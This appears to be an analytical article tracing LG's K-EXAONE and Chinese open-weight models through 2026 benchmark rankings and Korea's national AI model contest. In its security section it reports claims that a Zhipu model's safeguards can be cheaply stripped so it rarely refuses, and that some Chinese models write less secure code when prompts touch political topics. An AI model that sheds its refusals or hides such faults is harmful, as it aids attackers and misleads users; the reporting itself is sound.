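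I doubt that Anthropic invented the campaigns, because its account is so specific. But it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in presenting their progress as copied from others. The agencies' advisory also makes at least one odd claim. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

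Distillation could have added to the January scores. Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly wanted tool use and coding from Claude, and these skills match the phone support and command-line work on which K-EXAONE lost many of its points to GLM-4.7. LG AI Research had only hundreds of simulated tool tasks, so millions of worked examples from a strong model would have been a large advantage.

The volumes vary a lot, however. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to:

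**150,000 × 10,000 = 1.5 billion tokens**

That is about 0.01 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. A small set of good examples can matter much more in later training than in pre-training, but it can't have supplied most of the model's knowledge.

Results on Humanity's Last Exam support the same conclusion. In Zhipu's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 13.7 per cent, about the same as K-EXAONE, while GLM-4.7 scores 24.8 and DeepSeek V3.2 scores 25.1. Copying that Claude model would not have produced the Chinese models' lead on this test. Answers from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro might have helped more, since both score higher.

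The companies the agencies named also don't closely match the ranking. The agencies named Alibaba, which missed the top five, but not Xiaomi, whose model may have been one point behind the leader. Distillation probably helped some of these companies with agentic work, but it doesn't account for the whole Chinese lead.

### Behind the closed models

GLM-4.7 led the open-weight list but trailed GPT-5.2 by nine points on the full index. *State of AI* calls the gap between open-weight and closed models steady during 2025. Both improved at about the same rate.

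Developers' own figures show where the gap was. The table compares K-EXAONE and GLM-4.7 with Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro.

| Test | K-EXAONE | GLM-4.7 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 92.8 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 79.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.6 | 24.8 | 37.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 29.0 | 41.0 | 54.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.4 | 73.8 | 76.2 |

Zhipu's GLM-4.7 had caught up with Google's Gemini in competition mathematics and nearly caught up in repairing software. On the other three tests, which covered expert knowledge and command-line work, it was roughly halfway between LG's K-EXAONE and Gemini. The leading open-weight model in January was therefore still clearly behind the best proprietary models.

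The gap has changed. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American models on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

### Who uses the Chinese models?

Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading website for open models over the preceding year, according to the House chairmen's report, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That is a large share, but smaller than Chinese companies' share of the ranking's first five places, all of which they held.

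Downloads are a poor measure of use because an automated system may download the same file many times, while a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on a customised Qwen model, handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. By comparison, GLM-4.7's page on Hugging Face has shown about 41,000 downloads in a month.

The chairmen's investigation, which began in April 2026, gives a better idea of what American companies do with the models. It covered three companies that the committees chose as examples, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

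Airbnb also uses a Qwen model to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had spent at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed.

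Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Cursor's users had been relying on a Chinese model under an American name, and this use would not have shown up in a download count or a survey of those users.

### The security argument

The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

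They also worry about how the models behave. Bot Mutiny reports that they cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An ordinary coding test could easily miss this fault.

The chairmen are also concerned about misuse. They write that the newest Zhipu model can build complete cyberattacks without human help. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees also report that someone could cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. In one of their examples, an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in the autumn of 2026. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

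Companies that use Chinese models mainly cite price. Augusto Marietti, the chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios that flagship models were "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. The House committee chairmen acknowledge in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that Chinese models can offer competitive ability, lower costs and more customisation.

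The users also have a good answer to the concern about data. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees agree that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' information to China. The evidence on dependence is mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A Chinese developer can't switch off a model that a company has already downloaded, but it can refuse to publish the next one or charge for it, which could leave the user with an ageing model.

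Neither answer deals with hidden faults in a model's behaviour, which remain after a company moves the model to its own servers. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies will always ignore security in pursuit of lower costs. Misuse is a separate danger because it doesn't depend on who else has adopted the model, so a hacker could still download DeepSeek's weights even if Airbnb gave up Qwen.

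The chairmen would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, but they don't propose a general ban. They also want an American programme to build open-weight alternatives. A model from an allied country might also suit companies that are nervous about China. K-EXAONE was a weak candidate in January because of its score and its restrictive licence.

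## How long did seventh place last?

K-EXAONE had lost seventh place by March 2026, and by the end of April the ten leading open-weight models were all Chinese. The model stayed the same, but its score later fell from 32 to 22 and then to 14 because Artificial Analysis kept replacing the tests.

### Out of the top ten by April

Scores from January to April all use version 4.0 of the index. Moonshot and MiniMax released new models within five weeks of LG's announcement. Zhipu more than doubled the size of its flagship model with GLM-5, which took first place among open-weight models, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. These releases didn't change LG's rank on a list with one model per company, because all three companies were already ahead of it. Alibaba had been behind LG in January, but its Qwen3.5 scored 45 in March, which put LG eighth at best.

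Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives the order on 30 April.

| Model | Company | Access | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score on version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | closed | undisclosed | undisclosed | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | closed | undisclosed | undisclosed | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | closed | undisclosed | undisclosed | 57 |
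| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | open-weight | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 54 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | open-weight | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | open-weight | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 52 |
| K-EXAONE (January score) | LG AI Research | open-weight | 236 billion | 23 billion | 32 |

The top open-weight score had risen from 42 to 54 in less than four months, so K-EXAONE now trailed the leaders by 22 points instead of 10. On Terminal-Bench Hard, the command-line test, the three Chinese models scored between 43 and 46 per cent, about twice K-EXAONE's 22.7.

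The gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one had narrowed from nine points to six. The gap was wider on the hardest questions. On CritPt, the physics test, the three Chinese models scored between 4 and 12 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 27 per cent.

K-EXAONE was therefore out of the top ten by 30 April if we count every model. On a list with one model per company, like LG's in January, it may still have been tenth. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super were the two best models from outside China, so both were ahead of K-EXAONE. With Alibaba and the six companies from January, that makes nine companies ahead of LG. K-EXAONE would have ranked lower if any other company had a better model.

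### New tests in June, a new leader in July

Artificial Analysis switched to version 4.1 on 16 June, and the scores of existing models dropped immediately. Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 to 43 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro from 54 to 42. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost only 8 points, which moved it from third place among open-weight models to joint first. GPT-5.5 lost 5, so its lead over Kimi K2.6 grew from 6 points to 12, though neither model had changed.

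The table follows the leaders through the year. Scores can be compared only where the version is the same.

| Date in 2026 | Version | Leading open-weight models | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 4.0 | GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2, 42 | GPT-5.2, 51 |
| 30 April | 4.0 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
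| 17 July | 4.1 | Kimi K3, 57 | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| August | 4.1.1 | Kimi K3, 60 | Claude Opus 5, 63 |
| September | 4.3 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both at least 42 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 |

The June gap of 16 points overstates the difference for customers, because Claude Fable 5 was unavailable at the time. The best closed model they could use was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56.

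Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed most of the gap a month later. It ranked third among all models when it launched on 16 July, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). Six companies then had a model scoring above 50, and two of them, Moonshot and Zhipu, were Chinese.

Version 4.1.1 followed on 6 August, introducing the new graders and changing most scores by less than a point (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K3's listed score later changed from 57 to 60.

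Versions 4.2 and 4.3 came out in September with much harder tests of office and command-line work. On version 4.3, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was third among open-weight models with a score of 42, followed by the largest Qwen3.8 with 40 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro with 36, according to Artificial Analysis. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, joint leader in April, scored 26.

### The order at the end of the year

Version 5 came out on 27 October. Version 5.0.1, a minor update, averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Three of the ten tests from January remain, all in revised form: AA-Omniscience, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt. Together they make up 35 per cent of the score.

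Artificial Analysis listed these open-weight models in late November, one from each company:

| Model | Company | Country | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score on version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | China | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
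| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | China | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | China | 560 billion | 25 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
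| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models | United Arab Emirates | 375 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | United States | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | United States | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

The list has no Korean model, but it isn't a complete ranking. MiniMax is missing, and Alibaba's entry is a small model, although the company's 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 had done well in September.

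Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion total and 55 billion active parameters, came out on 1 December, too late for that list. By then Artificial Analysis was also ranking models on a separate Progress Index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates task difficulty and test-taker ability together. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *대형 오픈 웨이트 AI 모델 비교(>150B)*, a comparison of large open-weight models, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 337 on the index, Hy4 326, Ergo 323 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 321.

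These numbers are unrelated to the 46 and 35 in the table. But Ergo lies between Hy4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 35 and 33 on version 5.0.1, so I expect it would score about 34 on that version.

### How large is the Chinese lead?

Chinese companies still lead, but most of their lead comes from Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 15 points ahead of Inkling 2 Small, the best model from outside China on version 5.0.1. Tencent's Hy4, in second place, is only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small.

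Size accounts for some of Moonshot's lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost five times as many total parameters as Inkling 2 Small and six times as many active ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a fairer comparison. It has slightly fewer total and active parameters than Inkling and scores two points higher.

American companies caught up quickly in the autumn. In mid-October, the leading American open-weight model was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. On version 5.0.1, it scores less than half as high as Inkling.

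The Progress Index shows the same movement. The top twelve entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* on 20 November were all Chinese. About two weeks later, Ergo was third and Inkling 2 Small was seventh. Only two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Tencent, were then ahead of the best American one, compared with five in January. The three-point difference between Hy4 and Ergo is not very reliable, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's estimate fell from 341 to 337 in the same two weeks.

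Open-weight models as a group still score well below closed ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, scored 36 in November. Among the open-weight models in the table, only Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher.

### One model, three scores

K-EXAONE scored 32 in January on version 4.0 of the index. Artificial Analysis later gave it 22 on version 4.1.1 and 14 on version 4.3.2, and labelled both scores as estimates. The scores of other models that had not changed fell in much the same way.

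| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 or 4.3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | 26 |
| K-EXAONE | 32 | 22 (estimate) | 14 (estimate) |
| K-EXAONE's score as a share of MiMo's | 59% | 52% | 54% |

MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score fell by more than half between April and September. K-EXAONE's score fell by a slightly larger proportion, so the new tests suited it a little less well, but most of its drop was because the tests were harder.

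We can trace the drop from 32 to 22 fairly closely because Artificial Analysis published the weights for version 4.1, and LG AI Research lists K-EXAONE's score on the new customer-support test on its next model's download page. For version 4.0, we assume the same two-to-one weights as before.

| Test on version 4.0 | Points for K-EXAONE | Test on version 4.1.1 | Points for K-EXAONE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
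| τ²-Bench Telecom (74.3%) | 6.2 | τ³-Bench Banking (14.2%) | 2.0 | −4.2 |
| IFBench (64.7%) | 4.0 | removed | 0 | −4.0 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (22.7%) | 3.8 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (30.3%) | 4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, AA-LCR and CritPt | 13.0 | the same five | 12.5 | −0.5 |
| GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience (the remainder) | 5.1 | updated GDPval-AA, and AA-Omniscience | 2.7 | −2.4 |
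| **Total** | **32.1** | | **22.0** | **−10.1** |

Two changes account for about eight of the ten points. Artificial Analysis replaced a phone support test, on which K-EXAONE had done relatively well, with a much harder banking support test. It also removed IFBench, a saturated benchmark that had been raising K-EXAONE's total.

GDPval-AA, the office-work test, probably explains most of the last loss. It made up 20 per cent of version 4.1, more than any other test, and Artificial Analysis gives no points for a rating of 500 or lower. K-EXAONE's rating of 377, though from a later edition, suggests that it earned little or nothing on this test.

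The September changes lowered K-EXAONE's score further, from 22 to 14. About 11.5 of the 22 points had come from GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Bench Banking. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, and version 4.3 replaced the other two with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA, in which a model carries out office workflows across several business applications.

Version 4.2 had also added AA-Briefcase, a set of tasks from business projects lasting several weeks, and GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents. Under the version 4.3 weights, K-EXAONE earned about 8 of its 14 points on tests for which its score is known. That leaves only about 6 points from AA-Omniscience and the four new tests, which made up 40 per cent of the index.

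This assumes the estimates are sound, and it is unclear how Artificial Analysis makes them. The 22 fits K-EXAONE's known results, but the 14 is harder to check because so much of it depends on new tests. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE (Reasoning)* compares that 14 with a median of 19 for open-weight models of similar size, so K-EXAONE had fallen from seventh among all open-weight models to below the median for its size.

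K-EXAONE has no score on version 5.0.1. Artificial Analysis gives the reason as "No publicly available API", meaning no company offers the model as an online service that outsiders can send test questions to. Artificial Analysis recommends K-EXAONE 2.0 instead.

### K-EXAONE 2.0: why 31 is more than 32

LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It has 750 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and supports ten languages instead of six. In August it scored 31 on version 4.1.1, below several other Korean models.

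The original K-EXAONE's 32 was on version 4.0, so the two scores are not directly comparable. On version 4.1.1, the original has an estimated 22, about nine points below the new model.

LG's own results account for only part of that gain. LG's comparison of the two models includes six of the tests in version 4.1.1. With the published weights, the improvements on those six add up to 3.2 index points, including 2.2 from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The other roughly six points must come from GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, unless the estimate of 22 was too low. A better result on office work seems the most likely source, because the old model had much room to improve there.

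Nine points is still a modest gain for a model more than three times the size. Kimi K3 scored 60 on the same version. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, with less than 4% of K-EXAONE 2.0's parameters, scored 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs K-EXAONE*.

The way LG AI Research built K-EXAONE 2.0 probably explains much of this. It enlarged the existing K-EXAONE, a method called upcycling, and then continued the training. The model grew from 48 to 78 layers and from 128 to 256 experts per layer. In upcycling, the added parts usually start out as copies of the old ones, so the larger model contains little more knowledge than its predecessor until it has had a lot of further training.

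Each token still goes to only eight experts and the shared one, so active parameters rose by a factor of only 1.6, while total parameters rose by a factor of 3.2.

LG's scores fit this explanation. On the three knowledge tests, the new model gained less than five points or nothing at all, while it improved far more at repairing software, command-line work and finding details in long texts:

| Test | K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 | GLM-5.1 |
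|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 83.8 | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.6 | 18.3 | 31.0 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 14.2 | 14.2 | 11.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 30.3 | 43.8 | 61.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 49.4 | 68.2 | 73.6 |
| OpenAI-MRCR (finding details in long texts) | 52.3 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| ROK-Fortress (safety on sensitive Korean topics) | 60.9 | 89.5 | 73.2 |

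Zhipu's GLM-5.1, a leading open-weight model, is almost exactly the same size as LG's model, with 754 billion total and 40 billion active parameters, but better training put it far ahead on Humanity's Last Exam and command-line work.

LG's progress was also concentrated in areas the index doesn't measure. Two tests that aren't part of the index, OpenAI-MRCR and ROK-Fortress, account for almost half of the total improvement across the 24 tests on the download page.

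LG AI Research expected the criticism. Its co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, conceded that the gain over the first model might look gradual, but called this stage a technical test that LG had to go through on the way to a leading model (박, 2026, *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전*). He argued that small models alone could not close the gap with the big foreign companies. Qwen3.8 27B is a counterexample, although Alibaba also trains very large models and may have used one to train it.

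The larger model, K-EXAONE 2.0, also took much more hardware to run. The original needed at least three Nvidia A100 chips, while LG's instructions for the new model use sixteen of the newer H200s.

### K-EXAONE 2.5

K-EXAONE 2.5, the next version, is the best evidence for Lim's argument. LG AI Research presented it on 9 November 2026 as the August model with further training. The company claimed that a combined score on 24 measures had risen by more than 70 per cent in eight weeks (황, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*).

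LG must have calculated the 70 per cent rise using different tests from the 24 averaged in July, or a different way of combining them. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 70.1 out of 100 on the July average, and a 70 per cent rise would give 119. The percentage is therefore of little use for judging the size of the improvement.

LG compared the model with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which ranked third and fourth among the open-weight models on version 5.0.1.

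| Test | K-EXAONE 2.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 74.6 | 74.9 | 71.6 |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 78.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software development) | 59.2 | 58.4 | not reported |

If K-EXAONE 2.5 matched those two models across the whole index, it would score about 32 or 33 on version 5.0.1 and be near third place. But LG chose these three tests and ran them itself, and only AutomationBench is in the index, where it makes up 5 per cent of the score.

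Even that result isn't directly comparable, because LG used public tasks, while Artificial Analysis uses private ones and gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule while doing it. In September, GLM-5.3 scored 62.2 per cent on the private tasks, about nine points less than in LG's test. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two leading models on version 4.3, scored 68.5 per cent on the private tasks. Comparing that directly with LG's 74.6 would put LG ahead, which is implausible.

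LG AI Research opened K-EXAONE 2.5 to developers through a free online service, but did not announce downloadable weights. Without them, the model would not qualify for an open-weight ranking. Lim said LG was concentrating on its third model for the government's contest, a model it aims to finish by January 2027.

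## How did Korea's government use the index to choose its national models?

In August 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT based 25 of the 100 points in its national model project on the Intelligence Index. Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people, scored ten index points higher than any other team, but the ministry eliminated it. LG AI Research had the lowest index score of the four teams and advanced.

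### Five teams and rented chips

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the project's aim as producing a model that Korean organisations can train, change and run without depending on a foreign laboratory. The government announced the project in June 2025, and 15 consortia applied. In August it picked five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to drop one team about every six months and move that team's resources to the others. The last two would get help to build larger models during 2027.

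The state supplies chips, data and some money for hiring. For the first stage, it rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips from two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, for the other three teams to use. It also spent about $45 million on shared data for the teams, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts, and gave each team roughly $2 million to buy its own data. It offered each team $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at about $350 million, which is very little by the standards of American laboratories.

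SK Telecom's second-stage model gives an idea of what a team can do on this scale. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a budget of about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The model has 33 billion active parameters and learned from 8.2 trillion tokens in pre-training, so the usual estimate of training compute is:

**6 × 33 billion × 8.2 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs**

That is about the same as for the original K-EXAONE. SK Telecom had collected around 16.2 trillion tokens but had enough time and chips to use only half of them, much like LG in January.

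The chips for that one run would have cost about 8 billion won at the rate the ministry now expects to pay. The ministry estimates that 1,000 chips will cost 40 billion won over six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. That is roughly 9,100 won per chip per hour. The 8 billion won excludes failed runs, experiments and later training.

### What counts as a Korean model?

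The first stage ended in mid-January 2026, days after LG announced its seventh place. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert evaluation for 35 and user evaluation for 25. 서 reports that LG AI Research scored highest on the benchmarks, with 33.6 points. That is 84 per cent of the maximum, well above LG's average of 72 on the 13 tests it had publicised. The benchmark part must therefore have included other tests or converted the results in some way.

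NC AI finished last and was eliminated. The other four teams were supposed to advance, but the ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud because its model used vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family. Such encoders turn images and sound into numbers that a language model can process. K-EXAONE handles only text, so it didn't need them.

Naver argued that the encoders were separate networks and that it had its own versions ready to swap in. The rules had also been unclear. According to Kan and colleagues, the ministry decided only after the models had been submitted that teams could use foreign designs but had to train every component, including auxiliary ones, from scratch. Training from scratch means starting with fresh parameters instead of ones someone else has already trained.

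Naver had a fair complaint about the timing. It also depended little on Alibaba in practice, because Alibaba can't take back an encoder that Naver has downloaded. But the project was supposed to show that Korean companies could train such models themselves, and Naver hadn't shown that for the encoders it submitted.

The rule still allows a lot of foreign work. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from scratch, but it used DeepSeek's attention methods and took most of the English text from an Nvidia collection. It also generated some of the training text with "stronger open-source models" alongside its own, so A.X K2 learned partly from the output of other companies' models.

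With two teams gone, the ministry was one short of the four it had planned, so it held an extra contest. Motif won and joined in February. The company had split off from Moreh, a Korean maker of AI infrastructure software, only a year earlier. Its first model, released in June 2025, had 2.6 billion parameters.

The choice of reviewers for this extra contest came up at a parliamentary audit in October. Five of the eight reviewers had judged earlier rounds, and three of those five had sat on the panel that dropped Naver and NC AI, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. Experienced reviewers may judge more consistently, but the overlap gave a few people a lot of influence over who could compete.

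### The August scores

The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to test the four new models for the second stage. These are the results on version 4.1.1 of the index:

| Model | Team | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 billion | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion | 31 |

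The two start-ups beat the two large companies, using models less than half the size of their rivals'. Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world among all models and fourth among open-weight ones, according to Kim. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computation for Motif 3, including experiments, cost only about $15 million.

The other 75 points came from three sources, which 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, describes in detail:

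- **The state agency's benchmark (15 points).** The National Information Society Agency tested mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction-following.
- **Experts (35 points).** Three people from industry, five from universities and two from research institutes gave up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the expected impact. They also checked that each model met the minimum standard of independence.
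- **Users (25 points).** The heads of 49 AI start-ups gave up to 15 points, and 185 members of the public up to 10.

On 18 August the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had advanced and Motif had not, but it did not release the teams' scores. Two days later it published the top score for each item. It published each team's results on 27 August, after Motif had asked for full disclosure and the other teams had agreed.

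### How 16 points became four

The published scores fit a simple conversion rule:

**contest points = index score × 25 ÷ 100**

Motif's unrounded index score was 47.4, according to *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026). A quarter of that is 11.85, and the ministry gave Motif 11.9 points. By the same rule, LG's score of 31 was worth about 7.8 points, so the index could put Motif only about four points ahead of LG.

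The next table combines the scores in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) with the ministry's published averages for each item. The figures marked with a tilde come from subtraction and could be off by about 0.1.

| Part | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | ~8.8 | ~9.4 | ~7.8 | 11.9 |
| State agency's benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | ~13.3 | ~12.8 | 12.7 |
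| Experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Start-up heads | 15 | 11.6 | ~10.8 | ~11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public | 10 | ~7.5 | ~7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70.6** | **69.9** | **69.0** | **65.8** |

To overtake Motif, LG had to win back more than 4.1 points on everything else. It won back 7.3:

**0.1 (state benchmark) + 2.4 (experts) + 2.9 (start-up heads) + 1.9 (public) = 7.3**

That left LG 3.2 points ahead. The two groups of users accounted for 4.8 of the 7.3 points, enough to cancel Motif's lead on the index even without the experts' scores. If Motif had matched LG's user score, it would have tied with SK Telecom for first place, and LG would have been eliminated.

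Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, told reporters that the gaps were too small for any one item to have been decisive, and that the public's scores had not affected who was eliminated. Readers can check both statements against the scores.

| Scoring | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As used | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| Without the public | 63.1 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 60.1 | Motif |
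| Without the experts | 41.3 | 40.8 | 39.5 | 38.7 | Motif |
| Without any users | 51.5 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 51.7 | LG |
| Best index score worth all 25 points | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 | LG |

Ryu was right about the public. He was also right about single items if the scores from the start-up heads and the public count as separate items, because Motif stays last if either one is removed. But user evaluation was one of the contest's three official parts, and without it, LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif.

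### The ministry's reasons

*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Ryu praised Motif's technology but said the company did "somewhat" worse than the others on usability and applicability, "areas that carried a substantial weight of the 75 points". That makes usability sound like a larger part of the contest than it was. At most 40 of the 75 points were for use or impact, because 15 were for the state agency's benchmark and 20 were for the experts' view of each team's technology, results and plans.

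The ministry named strengths of each team that advanced. It praised LG's model for reliability and good risk management, and SK Telecom's for its performance in mathematics and Korean and its large-scale commercial use. It also noted that Upstage had connected its model to the internet portal Daum and was working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip company.

The ministry had raised the experts' points for impact from 10 to 15 after the first stage. The change didn't decide the result, because Motif trailed LG by only 2.4 points across all the experts' criteria and would have finished last even if the experts had rated the two equally.

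### Motif's objection

Motif at first accepted the result but filed an objection a week later. *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까* (이나연, 2026) reports that Motif wanted the detailed scores, the experts' criteria and an explanation of why its 16-point lead on the index had shrunk to about four points. Motif said it would not return for the third stage whatever the outcome.

The shrinking is partly due to the 25 per cent weight, but the index is also hard, and no model comes near 100. The leading model in August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 63, which would have earned 15.75 contest points, so more than nine of the 25 points were out of reach for any model in the world. The state agency's benchmark was much easier, and the four teams averaged 87 per cent on it. User evaluation had the same weight as the index, but the gap between first and last was 5.0 points, compared with 4.1 on the index.

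Lee Seung-hyun (2026), an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defends the conversion in an opinion piece, *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*. He argues that nobody knows quite what a gap between two index scores means in practice, so it would be wrong to carry the whole gap over into the contest. He also points out that the index tests only English, and that if it decided everything, every team would spend public money on climbing a private American company's leaderboard.

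His second argument is better than his first. Artificial Analysis puts its margin of error at less than one point, so a 16-point gap is real, though that doesn't show what it means for users. Kan and colleagues write that gaps of ten or more points have almost always accompanied a large improvement in ability, and they call Motif's last place "baffling". The rule also doesn't correct for uncertainty, since it only multiplies by a quarter.

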